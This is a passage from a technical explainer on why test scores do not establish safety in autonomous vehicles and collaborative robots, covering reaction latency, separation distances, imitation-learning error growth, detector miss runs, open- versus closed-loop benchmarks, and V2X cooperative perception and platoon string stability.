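The three motion terms add up to 1.15 m. Another 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person covers 0.16 m in that time and the robot 0.10 m.

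The other terms can be substantial when a camera and a neural network locate the person. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025) compares four kinds of network with a motion-capture system. The most accurate one labels individual body parts, and its depth error stayed below 15 cm at distances up to 4 m. The robot's own position error was about 1 cm. Adding these two allowances increases the example distance to 1.31 m. For a light curtain, the intrusion allowance in millimetres is C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects therefore adds 128 mm to the distance.

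The required separation distance also depends on how fast the person might move. ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s if the system does not measure the person's speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the lower speed shortens the distance by 18 cm. This reduction is safe only if nobody in the cell moves faster than 0.8 m/s. A reaching hand can, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses 2.0 m/s for it. A humanoid's stopping time also varies with how it is balancing and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured.

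A slow system costs production as well as space. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the same relationship as a speed limit for a robot at distance d from a person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time, a the robot's deceleration and C a minimum gap. Their robot reacts in 0.15 seconds, slows at 2.5 m/s² and keeps a gap of 0.25 m. With a person 1 m away and approaching at 1.6 m/s, it may move at up to 0.56 m/s. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would lower the limit to 0.36 m/s.

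### Why the slowest cycles matter most

Both distance formulas have to use the system's longest possible reaction time, because a person may step out during a slow cycle. Using the average would leave too little distance in many cycles.

Even a perfectly regular system responds to some events later than to others. The robot study measured this by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera took an image. The flash then appeared only in the next image, so most of the processing steps ran twice. If a system takes 100 ms to process each image and starts on the next one immediately, it responds to events after 100 to 200 ms.

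Processing time also varies, which engineers call jitter. Many detectors draw several boxes around one object and then remove the duplicates. *YOLO26* (2026) notes that this step makes latency vary in dense scenes. A car may therefore respond most slowly in a crowded street, where it is most likely to have to brake.

Sharing a processor makes latency vary more. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) examines a chip that runs driving software and cockpit functions together. With one existing scheduling method, the 99th percentile latency for driving tasks (the time within which 99% of runs finish) fell from 130 to 30 ms as more of the chip became available. The paper argues that predictable latency within the limit matters more than the lowest possible latency. This makes sense because engineers can allow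 for a constant delay of 80 ms more easily than one that is usually 30 ms and occasionally 130 ms.

A percentile is still weaker than a guaranteed maximum. At ten cycles a second, 360 cycles an hour take longer than the 99th percentile. Huang and colleagues use the 95th percentile, which leaves 1,800 slower cycles an hour. In their test, five of the six models timed in the car met a deadline of 1.2 seconds on inference alone, but only three met it when the test included the whole path from camera to plan. Laboratory timings were a poor guide to timings in the car, even with the same graphics card. For three of five models, inference times in the two settings differed by more than 10%.

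Designers must also decide what the machine does when a result is late. The simplest option is to repeat the last command, which can be dangerous. When Huang and colleagues tested this in simulation with a 500 ms deadline, SimLingo, a leading driving model, collided on 80% to 90% of routes.

Old data can also cause errors if the software treats it as current. In an early version of DrivingBench, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning a turn. The control software then rejected the turn, which had been valid, because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path. Ramabadran and colleagues later added a timestamp and the age of the image to every response, and made the car brake whenever a command expired.

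### How delay makes a loop unstable

Delay also disturbs movements that the machine corrects continuously, such as steering. Suppose that a car sways from side to side in its lane. If each correction uses a position that is τ seconds old, and the swaying has an angular frequency of ω radians per second, the correction lags behind the movement by

φ = ωτ

If a car sways from side to side once per second, a delay of 100 ms makes the steering lag by a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees, the steering pushes the car to the right when it is already too far right, and the swaying can grow. Part of the lag comes from the car itself, which takes time to move sideways after the wheel turns. The phase margin is how much more lag would bring the total to 180 degrees, measured at the frequency where the loop returns a disturbance at full strength. With a margin of 45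 degrees at one sway per second, another 125 ms of delay makes the loop unstable. Gentler corrections allow the loop to tolerate more delay, but the car then returns to its lane more slowly.

In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) tested their driving networks in simulation. With delays of up to 100 ms, the networks completed 92% to 100% of routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8%, and 83% to 100% of runs involved a collision. Weng and Yun link delay to phase lag and shrinking stability margins, but they did not measure the margins. The networks also issued commands less often as the delay grew, which may have contributed to the failures.

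By contrast, Huang and colleagues' test car completed all three trips at up to 4 m/s with plans that were typically 2.34 seconds old. Its controller followed a planned path and kept correcting the steering based on the car's current position, rather than repeating an old command, so the steering loop itself had little delay. Simulations in *Beyond Planning* (2026) support this explanation. A fast controller kept the car driving well when the perception network ran less often, but the same network failed at five updates a second if the car held each command.

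A fast controller does not help with a pedestrian who steps out after the camera has taken the image, because the plan does not include her. The 143 m test route had one right turn and little traffic, so the result provides little evidence of how old a plan can safely be when someone appears suddenly. In that case, the stopping-distance formula still applies, with the full delay from camera to brakes.

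### Choosing between accuracy and speed

Larger networks and sharper images usually improve detection but take longer to process. Stopping distance gives a simple way to compare two models. At 20 m/s, a car travels 6 m in 300 ms, so a model that takes 300 ms longer has to recognise pedestrians more than 6 m farther away to be worth the delay.

The better image size can change during a drive. Weng and Yun's network can process images at full size or at three-quarters of the width and height. The smaller images are quicker to process and good enough for following a lane, but the network misses more traffic lights in them. When the car switched to full-size images near the lights, red-light violations fell from 42 to 15 in one test and from 43 to 17 in another with longer delays. The car got the locations of the lights from the simulator, but a map could provide them on real roads.

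In Huang and colleagues' test car, the two models with the highest benchmark scores missed the deadline, and neither completed any of its five trips. LTF, an older and faster network with a lower score, completed all five. Latency probably does not explain both failures, because one model missed the deadline by only 4 ms.

Accuracy can also outweigh speed. In the robot study, the robot finished its screwdriving task fastest when it used the network that labels body parts, despite that network's high latency. The network located people more precisely, which allowed a smaller safety distance. The experiment involved only one person and one task.

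For a robot handling moving objects, the tolerable delay depends on the precision of the task. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the π0.5 model in simulation with targets moving at 0.1 m/s. A 100 ms delay cut its success at placing a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but its success at grasping a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. The placed bowl has to land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 1 cm in 100 ms. The study also compared places to run the model, using measured inference times and assumed network delays. With a slightly slower plate, the model placed the bowl successfully 84.5% of the time when it ran on the robot's own computer, with a latency of 73 ms, and 41.5% of the time when it ran on a more powerful computer in a distant data centre, with a latency of 218 ms.

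Ordinary detection tests don't measure this trade-off because they compare each output with the image that produced it, however long the network took. In 2020, researchers proposed a test called streaming perception, which continuously compares the detector's latest available output with the current scene. If a car crosses the road at 10 m/s and the detector's output is 100 ms old, the detected position is 1 m behind the true one and the score falls. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes how later work used this test to train detectors that predict where objects will be when the result is ready.

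Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. They found that the choice of computer can reverse the detectors' ranking. On a fast graphics card, a detector called BEVFormer scored 0.310 and a quicker one called BEVDet scored 0.289. On an older card, BEVFormer processed about one image every three seconds and its score fell to 0.074, while BEVDet still scored 0.254. Their own detector predicts each object's movement during the delay. On a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle, it kept about 80% of its score without a time limit.

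*StreamDAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for software that tracks an object in video at 30 frames a second. A slow model lost most of its accuracy when it had to reuse old results, and a faster design recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Prediction and faster processing both help with objects that are already in view and moving steadily, but prediction from an old image cannot show a pedestrian who was still behind a parked van when the camera took that image.

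## Why does a good test score not show that the loop is safe?

In an open-loop test, developers play a recorded drive to a driving model and compare each of its commands with what the human driver did. The commands do not affect the recording, so if the model steers towards the kerb, the next image still shows the road from the middle of the lane, where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car carries out each command, and the next image shows the result.

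Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cannot show whether errors build up or whether the model recovers from them, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving models, treats open-loop scores as supporting evidence. Some tests, such as the one in *DriveE2E* (2025), are partly closed-loop. The car receives new simulated images as it moves, but the other road users repeat recorded movements. Such a test can show that the car drifts out of its lane, but not how another driver would react if the car cut in.

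The usual tests of detectors are also open-loop. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) points out that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. Researchers still have no rigorous method for turning a model's score into a claim about the system.

### How one mistake leads to others

Many driving and robot models learn by imitating a human expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why a low error rate on the expert's recordings can be misleading. Suppose that the network chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encountered, and that it then acts for T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Its total cost J(π) can exceed the expert's cost J(π*) by up to ε times T squared:

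J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

One factor of T arises because the network has T chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because that mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway over the lane line. The training data contain no examples from there, so the network may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive.

A car that makes ten decisions a second for a minute takes 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would make 0.6 wrong decisions on average if mistakes did not affect later decisions, but the bound allows an extra cost of 360. A car that never recovered from its first mistake would spend about 150 steps off course on average. Since the cost cannot exceed the number of steps, T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT², where ε is the error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the two are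 equal after 100 seconds, and beyond that the limit is simply the maximum possible cost.

The remedy is to train the network on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this, DAgger. Developers let the network drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data include cars halfway over the lane line and the steering that brings them back. The extra cost is then at most roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the network itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 5 and ε is still 0.1%, the limit for the one-minute drive falls from 360 to about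 3.

DAgger helps much less when the car cannot recover from a mistake. If one wrong command puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

The quadratic bound also describes a worst case, which some problems reach, so it does not predict how a typical imitating car will drive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to T. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and one network must handle every step and be able to represent the expert exactly. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability.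 In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

Errors can also grow faster than the quadratic bound suggests, because that bound counts wrong actions, and a steering angle is almost always slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems where disturbances die away by themselves, any imitator whose actions vary smoothly and without randomness makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. Such exponential growth is not typical either, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions.

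More varied demonstrations reduce the problem, and so do networks that output several actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that carrying out more actions per decision leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. But this makes the robot slower to react. If it carries out eight actions at ten per second before using a new image, it may not respond to a worker's hand for 0.8 seconds unless a separate safeguard stops it.

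### How long misses last

A detector's misses tend to come in runs, and its average error rate does not show how long those runs are. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, the probability of missing her in ten successive images is 0.01 × q⁹, where q is the probability that a miss in one image is followed by a miss in the next.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Probability of ten misses in a row |
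|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 1% |

All four detectors find the pedestrian in 99% of images, so a test that scores images one at a time cannot tell them apart.

Measurements of how long real misses last are scarce, partly because standard detection scores leave out duration. Kaul and colleagues' 16-second miss is one example. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a shorter one from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. A lidar detector lost a distant car for three successive scans, probably because black surfaces absorb much of the laser light. If a tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence beforehand and treated misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, three misses would lower its estimate to 11%. If it allowed for persistent misses,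 the estimate would be 87.5%. Across the test recordings, this correction raised a standard tracking score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, so such misses may have been rare there.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of long misses on Apollo, an open-source driving system. In a simulator, they bypassed its perception software and gave it a list of the true objects, but deleted one vehicle from the list for random periods. Apollo had to approach this vehicle and follow it to a red light. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent any more collisions, but the length of the gaps had a large effect. In the motorway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), 27% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle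 ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

Short interruptions can be dangerous too. In another of Piazzoni and colleagues' tests, a pedestrian crossed the road and the system detected her in every image, but often mistook her for a new object. When this happened in about half the images, the system could not estimate her speed, and the car did not brake. A limit on how long the system may miss an object would not have caught this error.

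Tracking software is supposed to bridge gaps in detection, but its overall scores are a poor measure of how well it does so. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave several trackers the same detections from a robot moving among pedestrians. PedRefTrack and Fast-Poly had similar overall scores (29.7% and 27.5%), but after one second without detections, PedRefTrack still had the right person in the right place in 37% of cases and Fast-Poly in fewer than 1%. No tracker exceeded 50% without being given the true positions.

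*GateTrace* (2026) isolates the effect of when observations go missing in software that counts people's crossings in crowds. The software found about 90% of the crossings when half of the observations were missing at scattered moments, but about 22% when the same share was missing in continuous blocks.

### What average precision leaves out

The usual score for a detector is average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold, and average precision combines them over all thresholds. A detection typically counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 50% for a pedestrian or 70% for a car.

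Every labelled object of a given type has the same weight in a recall score. In a test set with 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, missing a distant parked car lowers the recall for cars by 0.1 percentage points, and missing a child in the automated vehicle's path lowers the recall for pedestrians by the same amount. Combining easy and hard cases can also mislead. *PEM* (2023) warns that statistics covering both hidden and fully visible objects may give a biased picture of a system's performance.

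A planner-aware metric counts an error only if it changes what the car does. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, define such errors using the safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for cautious driving. A dangerous error occurs when

perceived distance > safe distance > real distance

If the safe distance is 40 m, a 20 m error is harmless when a car 100 m away seems to be 120 m away. A 4 m error is dangerous when a car 38 m away seems to be 42 m away, because the planner will treat the gap as safe. An undetected car counts as infinitely far away. Oboril and colleagues call an error severe if the resulting collision could cause serious injury.

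Other metrics also depend on how long an error lasts. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts a detection error only if it persists in at least 10 of 15 frames, or half a second of video, which is roughly the time the car has to react. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lets testers ignore a single missed frame if they can prove it does not matter to the driving task.

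These metrics are a clear improvement for safety work, but the results apply only to one combination of detector and planner. Engineers who increase the safe distance have to repeat the analysis, because different errors become dangerous. To estimate a collision rate, Oboril and colleagues multiply the error rate by the probability of being in a dangerous situation, which assumes that the two are independent. Heavy rain can make that assumption false, because it both hides other cars and lengthens braking distances. A perception metric also cannot reveal a bad planner. When Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road, Apollo failed the test even with perfect perception.

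### When confidence is wrong

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, about 80% of the detections it makes with 80% confidence should be real. Average precision does not test calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If a software update halved every confidence, average precision would stay the same. But the robot cell described earlier discards detections below 80% confidence, so its robot would no longer slow down for anyone.

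Confidence can also become wrong when software combines several images. In another KITTI recording, the detector classified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle, with a confidence of about 15%, which is suitably low for a single image. But Motro and Ghosh show by calculation that a tracker could raise this to 99.8% if it treated four such detections as independent evidence, when they are the same mistake repeated. The car might then brake unnecessarily.

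Rain or fog can also make a detector less confident about a nearby vehicle, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows in simulated scenes. Low confidence is a useful warning, but in one scene the detector misses the vehicle completely and so gives no confidence score for it.

Miao and colleagues also collected 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors led to safety violations. They trained a second network to estimate the range of situations that could have produced the detector's output, and made the car respond to the most dangerous situation in that range. This prevented 33 of the 45 violations, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They suspect that the method failed in the other 12 because the estimated range was sometimes too narrow to include the true situation.

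### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

For complete driving models, researchers can check directly whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for models tested both ways. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, in which a simulated car drives 220 short routes among traffic that reacts to it. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. For example, hitting a pedestrian halves the score.

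The traditional open-loop score, which is the average distance between the model's planned path and the path the human took, was a poor guide to the driving scores of seven models. UniAD's paths were the closest to the human ones, with an error of 0.73 m, but its driving score of 37.7 was the second lowest. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 m, and the highest driving score, 65.9. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Recalculating it from their table gives only −0.14. With seven models, neither value differs significantly from zero.

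NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, predicts the driving score much better. It checks a four-second planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress towards the destination. Across eight models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, and only three of the 28 pairs of models were ranked in the opposite order. However, eight models is a small sample, and they also differed in their sensors and training data.

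Progress correlated more strongly with the driving score (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). SafeDrive had the best collision result in NAVSIM but came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately. Either way, a driving score that depends so heavily on finishing the route does not measure safety alone. The best models in their tables completed only about 70% of the routes without an infraction, so even in simulation they are far less reliable than a driverless car needs to be.

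*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests give different results. An open-loop test puts the model only in situations that the human driver reached, and often penalises it for a manoeuvre that differs from the driver's but is equally good. The recorded traffic does not react to the car. Closed-loop results depend on the controller and on the simulator, whose credibility is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues add that small deviations can accumulate. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second test, but on a full route it may miss a green light and eventually run out of time.

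A model can even score well in an open-loop test without any data about the road. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. This is presumably because a car usually keeps moving much as it did a moment before.

### What open-loop tests are good for

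Open-loop tests are still useful for screening new models and for checking that a software change has not made an existing model worse (regression testing). A closed-loop test in CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, takes hours per model, and the same model's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. Two of the leading models, SparseDriveV2 and HiP-AD, are only 2.4 points apart, so one run of each is not enough to tell which is better. An open-loop test gives nearly the same result every time, so engineers can use it to detect a small deterioration that the variation between closed-loop runs would hide.

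The best evidence for using open-loop scores in this way comes from a 2025 Waymo study that Wang and colleagues discuss. As Waymo increased the training data and computing power for one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law, so the open-loop test, which is easier to run, was a good guide to closed-loop failures. The relationship did not hold between different network designs. An open-loop score is therefore more trustworthy for comparing successive versions of a model than for choosing between two companies' systems.

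Screening also requires the right score. Hydra-NeXt drove best of the seven models in closed loop, but a developer who kept only the three models whose paths were closest to the human driver's would have rejected it before that test.

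## What changes when vehicles share data and act together?

A connected car can learn by radio about a pedestrian its own sensors cannot detect behind a parked van. Engineers call this communication V2X (vehicle-to-everything). The messages also introduce errors and delays that the receiving car's manufacturer does not control.

### What vehicles share

The simplest form of cooperation is status sharing, in which a vehicle broadcasts its own position, speed and size. With sensor sharing, it also sends what its sensors detect, which matters because pedestrians and most cars have no transmitter. Combining such data from several vehicles or roadside units is called cooperative perception. With intention sharing, a vehicle sends its planned path, so others need not guess whether it will change lanes. Vehicles can also agree on a manoeuvre. For example, a car joining a motorway might request a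 gap, and a car already on it might accept and slow down. A car that steers into a promised gap may crash if the gap is not there, whereas an incorrect position in a status message may cause only a needless warning.

Vehicles on public roads in 2026 mainly share their status and hazard warnings. Volkswagen has built about 2.3 million cars in Europe with its version of V2X, and they display the warnings in the cockpit, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. A Toyota engineer quoted in Traffic Technology Today gives figures of 2.5 million equipped vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units across Europe.

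The reporter 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, counts 344,000 new passenger cars with V2X in China in the first half of 2026, about 4% of the market, and more than 11,000 roadside units. Li Keqiang, chief scientist of the national centre for connected vehicles, expects carmakers to offer cooperative functions through in-car apps first and to link them to the driving software in 2027. For now, most V2X messages seem to be shown to the driver rather than used in a control loop.

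Sensor sharing already has standards but is still mostly at the trial stage. *CooperDrive* (2026) reports a road trial in which two cars detect objects independently and one sends its detections to the other, whose planning software is unchanged. Intention sharing and agreed manoeuvres are also still in trials and simulations.

### Radios and frequencies

Vehicles can share data using either of two incompatible families of radio. The older one, called DSRC (dedicated short-range communications) in the US, derives from Wi-Fi. The newer one, C-V2X, derives from mobile-phone standards but can also send messages directly between cars, without a phone network.

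The United States reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for vehicle communication in 1999. Two decades later, the planned DSRC services had not materialised, according to *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) by the FCC, the US communications regulator. The FCC therefore opened the lower 45 MHz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and kept 5.895–5.925 GHz for C-V2X. It will end DSRC operation on 14 December 2026.

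Europe reserves 5.875–5.935 GHz for road and urban rail systems and does not require a particular radio technology. Carter (2026) reports in *Volkswagen's Car2X technology connects vehicles for safer driving* that Volkswagen uses the Wi-Fi type, with a range of up to 800 metres. China has chosen C-V2X, in the band 5.905–5.925 GHz. Its standards have so far been voluntary, and 范 describes carmakers as reluctant to pay for a feature that attracts fewer buyers than a large screen. A draft Chinese standard would require C-V2X in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles from October 2028.

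### Why a line of vehicles needs a minimum gap

Platooning means driving several vehicles close together in a line under automatic control. Short gaps make better use of the road and can save lorries fuel by reducing air resistance. The danger is that a small disturbance at the front can grow as it passes back along the line.

Let eᵢ be vehicle i's desired gap minus its actual gap. The desired gap is d + hvᵢ, where d is the distance at standstill, vᵢ is the vehicle's speed and h is the time gap. If all the vehicles use the same controller, the error passes from one to the next as

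Eᵢ(s) = H(s) Eᵢ₋₁(s)

Here E is the error written in terms of frequency, and H is the factor by which each vehicle multiplies it. The line has string stability if no vehicle amplifies a disturbance of any frequency ω:

|H(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω

If the factor were 1.1, an error of 1 m would grow to 2.6 m ten vehicles later.

Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, start with a controller that uses only a vehicle's own sensors:

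uᵢ = −k_v(vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) − k_p eᵢ

The constants k_v and k_p set how strongly the vehicle corrects differences in speed and errors in the gap. Because the engine and brakes take time to build up force, the vehicle's acceleration follows the command u with an actuation lag τ. The factor is then

H(s) = (k_v s + k_p) / (τs³ + s² + (k_v + k_p h)s + k_p)

With G = k_v + k_p h, string stability requires that, for every ω,

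τ²ω⁴ + (1 − 2τG)ω² + G² − k_v² − 2k_p ≥ 0

For very slow disturbances, only the last three terms matter, and they can satisfy the condition only if hG ≥ 1, so a short gap requires strong corrections. But a vehicle with a long lag overshoots if it corrects too strongly. The middle term stays non-negative only if G ≤ 1/(2τ), which together with hG ≥ 1 gives h ≥ 2τ. If G is larger, the condition becomes (k_v − 1/(2τ))² ≤ k_p(h/τ − 2), which also requires h ≥ 2τ. The time gap must therefore be at least twice the longest actuation lag, τ₀.

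Radio relaxes this limit. If each vehicle receives the acceleration of the vehicle directly ahead, it can respond before the gap or the speed difference has changed much. Darbha and colleagues add this acceleration to the command with a weight k_a between 0 and 1, and the minimum becomes

h_min = 2τ₀ / (1 + k_a)

Data from several vehicles ahead reduce it further. The table uses a lag of 0.5 seconds and a speed of 25 m/s, and leaves out the standstill distance.

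| Data used | Minimum time gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 1.0 s | 25 m |
| Also the acceleration of the vehicle directly ahead | Just over 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Position, speed and acceleration of three vehicles ahead | Just over 0.25 s | 6.3 m |

### When a platoon loses its messages

If a line of vehicles running at the 0.5-second limit stops receiving messages, it must return to a 1-second gap, so each gap has to widen from 12.5 to 25 m. These increases add up along the line. With ten vehicles behind the leader, the last one has to fall back 125 m, which takes about 31 seconds if it drives 4 m/s slower than the leader. Until then, the vehicles are too close together for the line to be string stable. Darbha and colleagues mention that a researcher saw this instability in a platoon of three lorries without radio, at a gap of about 0.35 seconds.

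Some messages may also be lost. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020) replaces random losses with their average, so the time gap depends on the probability γ that a message arrives. In the formula above, k_a becomes γk_a. If 60% of messages arrive, the minimum gap for a 0.5-second lag is about 0.63 seconds, or 15.6 m at 25 m/s. The average is unreliable if losses come in runs, as a detector's misses do. During a two-second outage, the vehicles in the line receive no radio data, and a 0.63-second gap is too short.

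Late messages also lengthen the gap between vehicles. *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum gap that depends on how late the data from the vehicles ahead arrive.

String stability does not guarantee that vehicles will avoid a collision. Darbha and colleagues justify their linear model partly on the grounds that most manoeuvres do not push the brakes or engine to their limits, but emergency braking does. If a vehicle brakes hard from 25 m/s and the one 12.5 m behind it brakes equally hard half a second later, the gap closes completely. A platoon needs a separate calculation for emergency braking, based on stopping distances and differences between the vehicles' brakes.

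### Raw data, features or lists of objects

Vehicles can combine their sensor data at three stages. In early fusion, they exchange raw data such as lidar points. In intermediate fusion, each vehicle's network processes its own data and sends features, the numerical description the network would use to identify objects. In late fusion, each vehicle finishes detection and sends a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Early and intermediate fusion can reveal an object that no single vehicle could recognise, for example when each sees only a few lidar points of it, but they require much larger messages than late fusion.

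Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured how much the size of the shared data matters. They drove three cars with lidar, cameras and commercial C-V2X radios past a fourth set of sensors at a junction, and also recorded scenes on motorway ramps and in car parks. One intermediate-fusion network, V2VNet, needed 30 MB of data from a car's three partners for each detection cycle, which would have taken 107 seconds to send. With unlimited communication, its average precision was 0.81 on a lenient test that requires a 30% overlap between the detected and true boxes. With the real radio capacity, it fell to 0.32, slightly below the 0.34 to 0.38 that the cars achieved alone with a standard detector.

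Vehicles can send much smaller messages and still keep most of the benefit. In JigsawComm, a method from *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle sends a list of detected boxes and a few features from the places where it has the best view. The paper compares JigsawComm with other methods on the CooperScene recordings. The scores below are average precision in per cent, with a required overlap of 50%.

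| Method | Data per vehicle per cycle | Score with ideal delivery | Score at measured radio speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Lists of boxes only | 0.2 KB | 73.3 | Not given |
| JigsawComm | 2.1 KB | 79.8 | 74.5 |
| CodeFilling | 91 KB | 74.8 | 59.0 |
| CoSDH | 178 KB | 76.3 | 54.8 |
| V2X-ViT | 4,506 KB | 70.7 | 45.0 |

The simple object lists provide more than four-fifths of JigsawComm's gain. The same is true on V2X-Real, another set of real recordings, where sharing lists alone raised the score from 52.3 to 64.0 and adding features raised it to 66.2. This supports the decision by the standards bodies ETSI in Europe and SAE in the United States to put objects, rather than raw data or features, in their sensor-sharing messages. Lists locate objects less precisely than features do. When Wang and colleagues required a 70% overlap on V2X-Real, lists alone scored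 47.3 and features alone 53.0.

These are still open-loop scores. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tests such systems while they drive 32 routes, with delays and position errors added, and reports potential weaknesses in several key components.

### Old, misplaced and missing data

If a message is 200 ms old, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 3 m ahead of its reported position. The receiver can correct most of this error if the message includes a timestamp and the car's speed. Even if the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since the measurement, assuming a constant speed puts it only 12 cm too far ahead. But the correction requires accurate clocks. Wu and colleagues note that three earlier sets of recordings have timing errors of 30 to 50 ms between vehicles, or 45 to 75 cm at 15 m/s.

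*CoopTrack* (2025) tests how delayed roadside data affects a learned system. A 500 ms delay reduced its detection score by 15.3% and its tracking score by 31.8%. When the system predicted how the scene had changed during the delay, the losses fell to 3.8% and 6.8%. Tracking probably suffers more because it has to link the late positions to the right objects.

When a vehicle shares what it detects, errors in its own position or heading can make the receiver record cars that do not exist. The sender reports objects relative to itself, so if its satellite position is wrong by 2 m, every object in its message is misplaced by 2 m. A heading error shifts distant objects more than near ones, and an error of one degree moves an object 50 m away by 0.9 m. The receiver may then fail to match a reported car to one it has already detected, and add a second car to its picture of the road.

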